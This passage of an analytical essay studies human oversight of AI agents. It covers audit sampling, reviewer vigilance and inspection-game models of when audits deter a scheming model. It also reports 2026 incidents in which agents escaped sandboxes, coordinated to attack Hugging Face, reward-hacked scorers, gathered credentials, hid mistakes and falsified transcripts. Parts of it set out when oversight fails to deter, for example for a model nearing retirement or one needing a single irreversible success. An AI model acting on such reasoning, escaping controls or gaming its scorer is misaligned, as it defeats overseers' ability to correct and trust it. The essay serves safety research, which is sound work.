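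For AI audits, planted examples of deleted files may make reviewers better at noticing deleted files but no better at noticing altered safety research. The evidence for planted cases is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each scan. When Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* indicates that false feedback can help too, but a company could hardly deceive its auditors about their results for long.

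Planted cases measure reviewers' performance even if they don't improve it. Suppose a company adds five planted cases to the 50 cases its staff receive each week, so that about 9% of the caseload is planted. After a year it has 260 results. If the reviewers recognised 182 of the planted cases, *a* is about 70% for harm of that kind, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The estimate would probably be too high for other kinds of harm, because a company can plant only harms that somebody has already thought of.

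### Whether agents erode people's ability to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

One argument is that people using an agent have to judge whether each of its actions is safe while also trying to finish their own work. Repeated requests for approval interrupt that work, so people stop paying attention to the safety of the actions. The agent also does more of the skilled work, so users get less practice at it and understand less of what is going on. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to step in when a system fails as the system becomes able to do more without them.

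People then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The last step in the argument is that training could make careful review even rarer. If the agent's developer counts users' approvals as signs of success, a tired user's quick approval rewards the agent as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, even if the agent isn't scheming and the developer doesn't intend this.

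The evidence for these steps is uneven. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, which supports the claim about approval fatigue. The evidence for a loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

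Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed.

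That interpretation is plausible for ordinary mistakes but less convincing for hidden harm, because the most common reasons for interrupting were practical. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A developer who stops an agent because it is taking too long may not be looking for sabotage.

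Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also want companies to separate the people who oversee an agent from those who benefit from its output, which favors specialist auditors over busy users. A company could check whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases and call for a break when someone misses a planted case. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to score well on these measures without reviewing any better. Breaks have the longest record of evidence among these proposals, going back to Mackworth.

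### What length does to review

Most uses of coding agents are short. Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing agents whose work could take days or even weeks.

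People are less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

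Waiting for a monitor to block something doesn't solve this problem. If each action in a 1,000-step task independently had a one in 47,000 chance of being blocked, the rate on Anthropic's internal platform, the probability of at least one block would be

1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^1,000 ≈ 2%

About 98% of such tasks would therefore finish without a block to draw anyone's attention. A task would need about 33,000 steps to have a 50% chance of at least one block. In practice, blocks probably cluster in tasks that are going wrong, so the share of tasks with a block would be even lower than 2%.

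Reading every step is no easier. At 30 seconds a step, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to read a 1,000-step transcript, and in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, observers' accuracy fell steeply within half an hour.

A reviewer could also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps, each of which looks acceptable on its own. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a project folder on Monday because the project needs it, then publish the folder on Thursday. Publishing would look fine to a reviewer who believes the folder contains only code, but it would expose the customer list. To catch this, the reviewer would have to remember Monday's step after reviewing hundreds of others.

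The same problem arises when an agent's role grows gradually. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that an agent may gain access to more and more tools without anyone reconsidering whether its original task justifies them. No single addition looks like an incident. He also thinks monitoring suffers when a company hasn't clearly specified what an agent may do, because the monitor has no definite rule to apply.

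When several agents share a task, the steps that together cause harm may be in different transcripts. One agent could copy the list and another could publish the folder, and someone who read all of either transcript would find nothing wrong. Arora says none of the roughly 700 agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looked suspicious individually. A larger audit budget wouldn't solve this if each auditor still read one transcript at a time.

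### Plans, summaries and whole sequences

A user who approves a plan makes one decision instead of hundreds, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't measure how often they notice danger. Anthropic could measure this by repeating its experiment with a dangerous plan in place of a dangerous command.

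Plan approval also covers only what the agent proposes to do. A scheming model could present a harmless plan and then depart from it, so someone or something must still compare its actions with the plan. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related approach, batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and a person then examines all the changes together. This makes connections between steps easier to see, but it comes too late to prevent steps that can't be undone.

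AI-written summaries could reduce eight hours of reading to a few minutes, but the reviewer then depends on the summary to include whatever matters. If the summary mentions the harmful part 80% of the time, and the reviewer recognises the harm in 70% of those cases, *a* is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. It could be much lower if the agent summarises its own work, because agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking summaries against the raw record of actions, which a separate monitor could do for every task. They also warn that explanations can increase people's trust even when they are wrong, so a fluent summary might make a reviewer less careful.

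OpenAI has done the most to monitor whole sequences of actions. After the failures that led it to pause access to its long-running model, it built a monitor that follows the agent's entire trajectory for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and it already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious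 circumvention of the safeguards. It is hard to credit the monitor alone for this, because OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

Users may still be a weak point in this system. They will probably give more attention to a pause that happens once a month than to the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, but frequent false alarms would make the pauses routine too. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

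Monitoring a whole sequence of actions also requires a complete record of it. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that arrive from customers' own software, so it sees individual actions without knowing which belong to the same task. Arora points out that if agents from two companies work together, each company sees only its own half. For much of a model's public use, the developer may therefore be unable to read a complete transcript however many auditors it employs, and only its customers could put the steps back together.

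## Which actions to audit, and whether audits deter

Since reviewers can read so little and miss many of the problems in what they do read, a company has to choose carefully which actions to audit. The choice also matters for premise 4, that the prospect of later discovery would not deter a scheming model, because audits can only deter a harmful action if reviewers might check it.

### Random, targeted and mixed audits

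Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff can audit 100 of them. The monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Of the 99,000 it doesn't flag, 99 are harmful, or one in 1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that auditors choose at random within each group and recognise every harmful transcript they read.

| Audits each week | Harmful transcripts found in a year | Unflagged transcripts read in a year | Chance of finding any harm the monitor missed |
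|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from all transcripts | about 10 | about 5,150 | 99% |
| 100 from flagged transcripts | 520 | none | none |
| 80 flagged, 20 unflagged | about 417 | 1,040 | 65% |

Targeted audits find about 50 times as many harmful transcripts as the same number of random ones. At 45 minutes an audit, finding one takes 7.5 hours of targeted auditing or about 377 hours of random auditing. The monitor is missing 99 harmful transcripts a week, but the targeted audits would give the same result if it were missing 9,900.

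The mixture gives up a fifth of the flagged harm to get some information about the rest. If one of the 1,040 unflagged transcripts turned out to be harmful, the best estimate would be that the monitor misses about 95 harmful transcripts a week, but the 95% range would run from about two to about 530. Even so, the company could use the example to improve its monitor.

A plain random sample still rarely includes small categories of work. Suppose 100 of the unflagged transcripts each week involve changes to the company's own monitoring code. Twenty random audits a week would reach one of these about once a year. Reserving two of the 20 for this category would raise that to 104 a year, and each such transcript would have a 2% chance of being audited. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports a similar result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort into the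 categories where violators gain the most, and that violations will also be concentrated there.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends two kinds of audit for groups of agents that might work together against their overseers. Some are triggered when monitoring crosses a threshold, and others are random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect an audit. An audit may involve reconstructing everything the agents sent one another, or replaying the episode under different conditions to see whether they coordinate again. These audits would take much longer than reading one transcript, so a team with time for 100 ordinary audits might complete only a few.

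### The basic inspection game

Random audits may also change what a model does, even if they find very little. Game theorists have studied this kind of effect since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the resulting game-theoretic models, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following the rules.

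In the simplest version, the other party gets nothing by obeying. It gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *L* from a detected one. If the catch rate is *d*, the expected value of a violation is

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

This is negative, so that violation doesn't pay, when

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a state tempted to break an arms treaty. Two cases show how much the condition depends on the ratio of *G* to *L*.

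If *L* is nine times *G*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A model that expects to lose that much has reason to behave well even under mediocre oversight. At a catch rate of 90%, a violation has an expected value of −8*G*.

If *G* is 99 times *L*, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. At the same catch rate of 90%, a violation is worth +9*L* on average, so a monitor that would easily deter the first model does not deter the second. This is troubling because the harms that would benefit a scheming model most, such as permanently escaping its developer's control, are likely to be the ones people most need to prevent, and a model that could fully succeed at them might have little to lose by failing.

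It is also hard to establish that a catch rate is above 99%. By the rule of three, the company would need to plant about 300 cases and catch every one, and the result would apply only to harms like the planted ones. For the 10% threshold, catching both of two planted cases would be strong evidence, since a system with a catch rate of 10% or less would do that at most 1% of the time.

Random audits add so little to the catch rate that any deterrence comes mainly from the monitor and from how the company responds to what it finds.

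False alarms make deterrence harder. Suppose an innocent model has a probability α of setting off a false alarm, and each false alarm costs it *F*. Good behaviour is then worth −α*F* instead of zero, and the threshold rises to

(*G* + α*F*)/(*G* + *L*)

With *L* at nine times *G*, *F* at five times *G* and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. Retraining or restricting a model on every weak suspicion gives it less reason to behave well. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes a graded response that would reduce this problem. A low-confidence flag leads to closer scrutiny, an audit that produces moderate confidence leads to limits on communication, and only high confidence leads to sanctions.

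### Why inspectors are tempted to stop

The threshold is based on a fixed catch rate, but inspectors can choose whether to check. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Checking tickets wastes money if every passenger pays, but passengers have no financial reason to pay if nobody checks. Neither side can stick to one choice, so in equilibrium both act partly at random.

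If a fare is €3, a fine is €60 and each check costs €1, the inspector should check 3/60 of passengers, or 5%, because a passenger who doesn't pay then expects to lose €3 in fines, the price of a ticket. One passenger in 60 travels without paying, which is just enough for the fines to cover the cost of checking.

If the fine rises to €120, the operator needs to check only 2.5% of passengers. Fare dodging also falls, to one passenger in 120. It falls only because the operator collects the fines and so has more to gain from each check, whereas an AI company collects nothing when it withdraws a model.

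*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyses a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks it. A larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well, which depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. It could happen in a company if managers trusted the threat of withdrawal so much that they stopped paying for audits.

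In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but they also reduced violations more than it predicts. Researchers have debated whether the paradox holds when the game is repeated or has more than two players, and both are true of a company's relationship with its agents.

An inspector can avoid this problem by committing in advance. In one of Avenhaus's models, the inspector credibly announces how strict the checks will be, and obeying the rules becomes an equilibrium even though the checks sometimes raise false alarms. A company could similarly commit to a minimum number of random audits, to be completed even if earlier audits found no violations, and have an outside body confirm that it completed them. The company would announce the audit rate but not which transcripts it will read. This helps only if the catch rate is above the threshold, because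 a scheming model could infer from a lower announced rate that it would gain by breaking the rules.

In Munich, the rate of checks was close to what the theory recommends, but the results departed from the model, and fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before a check, so the checks weren't truly random. An AI company would need to choose its random audits after the work is finished and prevent its agents from accessing the selection.

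The mathematics of auditing is less developed for cases where verification is unreliable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for agents that respond strategically, but leaves extending its guarantees to noisy or partial verification as an open problem. AI audits always have this problem, because a reviewer can read a harmful transcript and approve it.

### The probability and size of punishment

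The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats offending as an ordinary choice under risk. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time and resources in another way. The expected utility of an offence is

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment in money terms and *U* is the person's utility function. For someone who cares only about average income, and whose alternative is worth nothing, the offence stops paying when *p* is above *Y*/*f*. This is the same threshold as before, because *Y* is *G* and *f* is *G* + *L*.

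For a risk-neutral person, a 10% chance of a punishment ten times the gain deters as much as a 1% chance of a punishment 100 times the gain. Police and courts cost money, so Becker finds that society would lose least by making convictions very rare and punishments very severe.

Someone who likes risk is deterred more by an increase in the probability of conviction than by an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and the reverse is true of someone who dislikes risk. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect, which Becker interprets as a sign that offenders like risk.

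An AI company is unlikely to save money on detection by making punishments more severe. It can retrain a model, withdraw every copy and control the successors more tightly, but it can't make the punishment 100 times worse than that. If the model doesn't care about any of these outcomes, *L* is close to zero, whatever the company threatens.

These penalties also hurt the company. Becker points out that a fine costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money, whereas imprisonment burdens the public as well as the offender. Withdrawing a model is more like imprisonment, because the company loses revenue and its customers lose a tool they depend on. A developer's threat to withdraw a model over a single ambiguous incident may therefore not be credible to the model.

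Withdrawing a model after the first detection also ends its attempts, even if the threat of withdrawal never influenced it. Becker notes that a prison sentence may reduce crime in the same way, simply because the offender can't commit offences while in prison. The limit of about 0.11 undetected successes at a 90% catch rate depends on withdrawal ending the attempts, so it still holds for a model that nothing can deter.

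### Evidence from tax audits

Tax collection is a useful test of these ideas because tax authorities audit few returns and most people know it. Suppose an authority audits 2% of returns, always finds any hidden income in them, and charges the unpaid tax plus a penalty of the same amount. A person who hides income saves the tax if not audited and loses the penalty if audited, so *G* equals *L* and the threshold is 50%. The audit share is far below that, so everyone who cares only about money should cheat.

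Most people in Denmark didn't cheat much on their taxes. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran a field experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, they randomly chose half for thorough audits and left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

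The first-year audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported most income, so the overall rate of evasion was modest.

The random assignment also made it possible to test deterrence. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year than people who hadn't, and so did people who received a threatening letter. Neither audits nor letters affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

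These results fit the inspection game well if we use the catch rate instead of the audit share. A computer can compare every return with what employers and banks have reported, so someone who leaves out a salary is very likely to be caught even if no official reads the return. For self-reported income, the catch rate is much closer to the audit share, and people evade more. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes complied mostly because they could not cheat successfully, rather than because they were unwilling to try.

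The letters also matter for premise 4 because they changed people's expectations before any new audit took place, so an audit can affect behaviour without finding anything. But the effect depended on people reading the letter, believing it and having time to change what they reported. A company can't assume that its audit policy will change a model's expectations in the same way.

### Outside records of what an agent did

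An agent's summary of its work, its written reasoning, and its comments on its own code are like self-reported income. The closest equivalent of an employer's report is a record that the agent can't alter, such as network logs on a separate machine, a cloud provider's bill, or the history of changes kept by a code-hosting service.

Software can compare these records with the agent's account of every task. If an agent reports connecting to three outside services and the network log shows four, the mismatch can trigger an audit. OpenAI compares transcripts with network records in this way for sensitive work. A company with a small audit budget would probably gain more from these comparisons than from a modest increase in random reading, because the comparisons raise the catch rate across all the agent's work.

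The comparison with tax has serious limits, however. A tax authority can check the salary on a return against the employer's figure. A network log might show that an agent sent 40 megabytes to an approved storage service, but not whether the files should have gone there. Someone still has to judge whether the action was harmful, and a complete log doesn't improve that judgement much.

Some harm leaves no useful outside record. If an agent deliberately chooses a weak test for safety research, the network log and code history will accurately record what it did, and nothing in them will contradict its report. An auditor has to understand the research to notice the problem, just as someone auditing a self-employed person has to understand the business to notice that something is missing.

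Employers and banks are also separate from the taxpayer, whereas an AI company may run the agent, the monitor and the logging system on the same infrastructure. Other agents may help maintain all three, and the logs then provide independent evidence only if none of those agents can change them. The logs may also cover only the company's own computers, while much of a customer's activity takes place on other systems.

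The Danish results are averages across thousands of people, some of whom are honest regardless of the risk. If a letter persuades a tenth of evaders to comply, the authority collects more tax, but copies of one model might nearly all respond to the threat of an audit or nearly all ignore it. The experiment also measured only the evasion that auditors could find, so it is weaker evidence about the most skilful evaders, whom a capable scheming model would most resemble.

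### What a scheming model could lose

For a scheming model, *L* could be very large. Its plan depends on keeping its aims and its access, and discovery puts both at risk in every copy at once. Retraining might remove the aims, and withdrawing the model would end the opportunities it had been waiting for. Tighter controls on its successors would reduce the chance that any of them could carry out the plan instead. Developers could also use the example of its behaviour to look for the same aims in other models.

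A patient model, one that has behaved well for years in the hope of a large success, has the most to lose from being caught in a small violation. If it expects its future opportunities to be worth nine times as much as the present one, a catch rate above 10% would make it wait. This deterrence works well against minor sabotage, but it weakens when the opportunity the model was waiting for arrives, because the model no longer gives up something better by acting.

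The model may also expect its developers to replace it whether or not it is caught. Suppose a violation today is worth 1 to it, and each further month in use is worth 0.5. If the model loses only its remaining time in use when it is caught, the catch rate needed to deter it rises steeply as that time runs out.

| Time left in use | Loss from discovery | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9 | 10% |
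| 6 months | 3 | 25% |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 week | about 0.12 | about 90% |

A model that expects no future benefits loses nothing if an audit catches it misbehaving. This could be common, since companies replace models often. Overseers therefore have a reason to withdraw a model's most dangerous permissions before they retire it. The problem is much smaller if the model cares what happens to its successors, because being caught could still damage their prospects after it is retired. Whether it would care depends on how similar it expects their aims to be to its own.

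### Whether stored records deter

Developers may also discover an action long after it happened, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts. Each violation raises the chance that such a search will catch the model. If a model commits 20 violations and a later search has an independent 10% chance of finding each one, the search has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

Stored records can therefore change the decision even when today's oversight is weak. Take the case in which *L* is nine times *G*, and suppose the first check has only a 5% chance of catching a violation. The expected value of a violation is 0.95*G* − 0.05 × 9*G*, or +0.5*G*, so it pays. Now suppose a later search finds 20% of what the first check missed. The model keeps its gain in those cases but then suffers the full loss, for a net result of −8*G*. The expected value becomes

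0.05 × (−9*G*) + 0.19 × (−8*G*) + 0.76 × *G* ≈ −1.2*G*

Even a fairly poor search of old records makes this violation not worth the risk, provided that the model expects the search and still cares about the loss when the search happens.

Discovery that is certain can deter even if it comes late. Avenhaus analyses a facility that inspectors visit during the year, with a final inspection that always finds any violation. The violator gains more the longer the violation goes undiscovered, but the penalty is fixed. If the penalty is larger than a full year's gain, the final inspection is enough to deter violations without the earlier visits. If an AI model gained 1 a month from slowly diverting computing power and would lose 9 on discovery, a search certain to find the diversion after seven months would leave it 2 worse off, but one after 12 months would leave it 3 better off.

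The gain from many violations doesn't grow steadily. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements with a *critical time*, the longest a violation can go undetected before inspection has failed in its purpose. If an agent steals a valuable file, the critical time may be only minutes, so a later search could lead to a penalty but couldn't recover the secret.

A model is hardest to deter when it would accept almost any penalty for one success. If *G* is 99 times *L*, even certain discovery the following year wouldn't deter it, because it would keep a gain of 99 and lose 1. It may avoid even that loss if its success leaves the developers unable to retrain or withdraw it. Better records would help only if they led to an earlier response.

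Premise 4 is therefore weak for slow or repeated harm by a model with a long future, as long as the company keeps good records and is willing to act on them. It is much stronger for a model that is about to be replaced or needs only one irreversible success. Reducing *G* does more to prevent that kind of success than adding audits. If no agent has permission to copy the model's weights or switch off its monitoring, a model will find it much harder to gain enough to make getting caught worthwhile.

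## Whether training is watched more closely than deployment

Premise 5 is that a scheming model had fewer real opportunities in training than in deployment, or that its developers watched it more closely in training. Either would give the model a reason to wait. But if training offers real opportunities and developers watch the model less closely there, it may do better by acting before release, and the argument's conclusion fails. In 2026, AI companies disclosed enough about what their agents did before release to test both claims.

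### Counting chances before and after release

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, each with a batch of episodes, so the total number of episodes is the number of steps times the batch size. A run of 10,000 steps with 500 episodes per step would contain 5 million episodes. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and a large company's run could be many times bigger.

Anthropic's research agents took over a billion actions in August, about 200 times the number of episodes in the training run. But each episode is a whole attempt at a task and can contain many actions. If an average episode took 50 actions, the run's 5 million episodes would contain 250 million actions, about a quarter of the agents' total for the month. With 2,000 attempts at each training step instead of 500, the run would match the whole month. After a year at August's rate, the agents would have taken 12 billion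 actions, about 12 times as many as that larger run, not counting customers' use.

Both totals include activity that gives a model no opportunity to do real harm. A model harms nobody by answering a maths problem wrongly in training or deleting practice files in a sandbox. A deployed agent, however, may have real passwords, customer data and permission to change live systems. If one in 100,000 of a billion monthly deployed actions were a real opportunity for harm, there would be 10,000 such opportunities a month. Training would offer none if every sandbox worked perfectly, regardless of the number of episodes.

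Sandboxes sometimes fail, and because practice environments may share services, thousands of agents can exploit a single weakness at once. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests beginning on 8 July. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 began to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack was serious even though it involved a tiny number of agents compared with a month of deployment.

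### What agents did before release

| Incident | Stage | When it happened | When the company noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet | Training | From May | Late May, in part |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | 11–13 July | 19–20 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Testing | From April | By 30 July |
| OpenAI agents access a New South Wales government website | Training or testing | June | 29 September |
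| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | Training | 20 September | Apparently the same day |

The Hugging Face attack took place during testing, but the behaviour behind it first appeared in training. According to CyberScoop, the earliest relevant activity came on 8 May, when a model in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible.

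OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, and that an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not realise how significant it was. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of a shared service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed.

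The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July OpenAI connected their activity to the attack. The alert came 72 days after the first activity in training. OpenAI's staff had already seen symptoms twice, so the delay depended less on how much they read than on whether they understood it and told the right colleagues.

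Anthropic's incidents also happened in testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Claude models that reached the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and then got into outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests date back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anthropic may have known about the breaches before disclosing them, so the gap of three to four months is only an upper limit on how long discovery took.

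OpenAI found the June access to the New South Wales website by searching old records. It is less certain here whether the access happened in training or deployment, but Zahn reported that the activity under review happened during training and testing. OpenAI has also disclosed that an agent accessed Australia's Medicare website. The Indian Express reports that the agent was asked to summarise public data on medical spending and tried another route after its first attempt failed. Arora, the Monash cybersecurity specialist, thinks a monitor should treat that sequence as a warning sign.

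OpenAI reacted much faster on 20 September. According to the company's account, summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision hours after a disclosure on 25 September, but OpenAI probably announced the pause that day rather than starting it.

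The 25 September disclosure covered several incidents from the summer in which agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Other discoveries took longer to become public. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

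Counts of incidents vary by source. Scripps News reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, including cases in which models concealed mistakes or sought credentials they had no permission to use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes California's lawsuit against the company, which alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. OpenAI's best-documented cases were found through an outage, a security alert and a search of old records, so all these counts probably under-represent less noticeable misconduct.

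### Misconduct without evidence of scheming

Agents had real opportunities before release and took some of them. These incidents alone do not show scheming, which would mean behaving well now to achieve something later.

METR found a more immediate motive. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July tests, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer intended.

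A patient schemer would have had good reason to stay out of the attack. It alerted security teams at two companies, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. The agents also described their actions in written reasoning that investigators could read. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

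This evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training. A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and OpenAI describes agents that gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the others. Gathering power for later use is part of what makes a scheming model dangerous, even though the aim here was a better test score.

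The pattern across stages was the reverse of what would be expected from a scheming model, which would behave well in tests and worse in real use. OpenAI tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the evaluation used the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. This was still a test, so it doesn't show how the model would behave with customers, but the more likely explanation is that the production setup discourages misconduct. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training.

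A scheming model in the same position would have had an opportunity whatever the other agents' motives. Suppose a harmful action gains 1 if nobody detects it and loses 1 if somebody does. With a catch rate of 30% in a poorly monitored test, the action's expected value is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4. With a catch rate of 90% after release, it is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. If the loss stays the same, acting after release is the better choice only if the gain there is more than 13 times as large. It could be, since a released model may have far more valuable things within reach, but this has to be shown for the particular model and its permissions.

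### Comparing scrutiny in training and use

Every episode in reinforcement learning gets an automatic score, but the score measures task completion without checking for misconduct, and it can even reward misconduct. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Poorly monitored training can strengthen a habit and pass it on to every later copy of the model. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent that cheats for one customer does not automatically become more likely to cheat for the next.

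OpenAI's separate monitors for misconduct did not cover every training run that used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated them on internal deployment and on training its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the July tests, and neither did the classifiers and automatic review that it applied to customers' use. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

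People may read a larger share of training than of deployed use because there is less of it. If a team read 50 transcripts a week during a ten-week run of 5 million episodes, it would read one in 10,000 episodes, at least 100 times the estimated share on Anthropic's internal platform. But a researcher who opens a training transcript may want to know why a task failed, not whether the agent did any harm. People also have to vet the training tasks, and Anthropic had fallen behind on this by the spring of 2026. Such vetting should find faults like the impossible spreadsheet task in May.

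A company can respond more drastically to misconduct it detects before release, because no customer depends on a model in training. It can stop the run, change the scoring or discard the weights. OpenAI twice stopped training its latest models for well over a week. Most detections in training have a much milder result, however, because a scorer that detects misconduct may just give the episode a low score. The model then becomes less likely to repeat that misconduct, but not necessarily less likely to do something similar that the scorer would miss.

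Overseers probably also have better stored records of training than of deployment. OpenAI kept enough training records to find incidents months later, whereas privacy rules and customers' separate systems make it harder to assemble complete records of public use. The records still need protection from the agents they describe. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the July transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. An auditor is less likely to recognise harm in an altered transcript, and the catch-rate formula does not separate misses caused by altered records from misses caused by the auditor.

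Until August, monitoring was faster for customers' use than for training and testing. A classifier or automatic reviewer can stop a customer's agent before it acts, while OpenAI needed nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The 30-minute limits that OpenAI set in August apply to training and testing with tools, and alerts from the training of its most advanced models also reached staff outside working hours. For those models, training may now get the faster human response. The claim that developers watch training more closely than deployment was therefore wrong about OpenAI's July tests, but it is probably becoming true of its largest training runs.

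### How oversight of training changed

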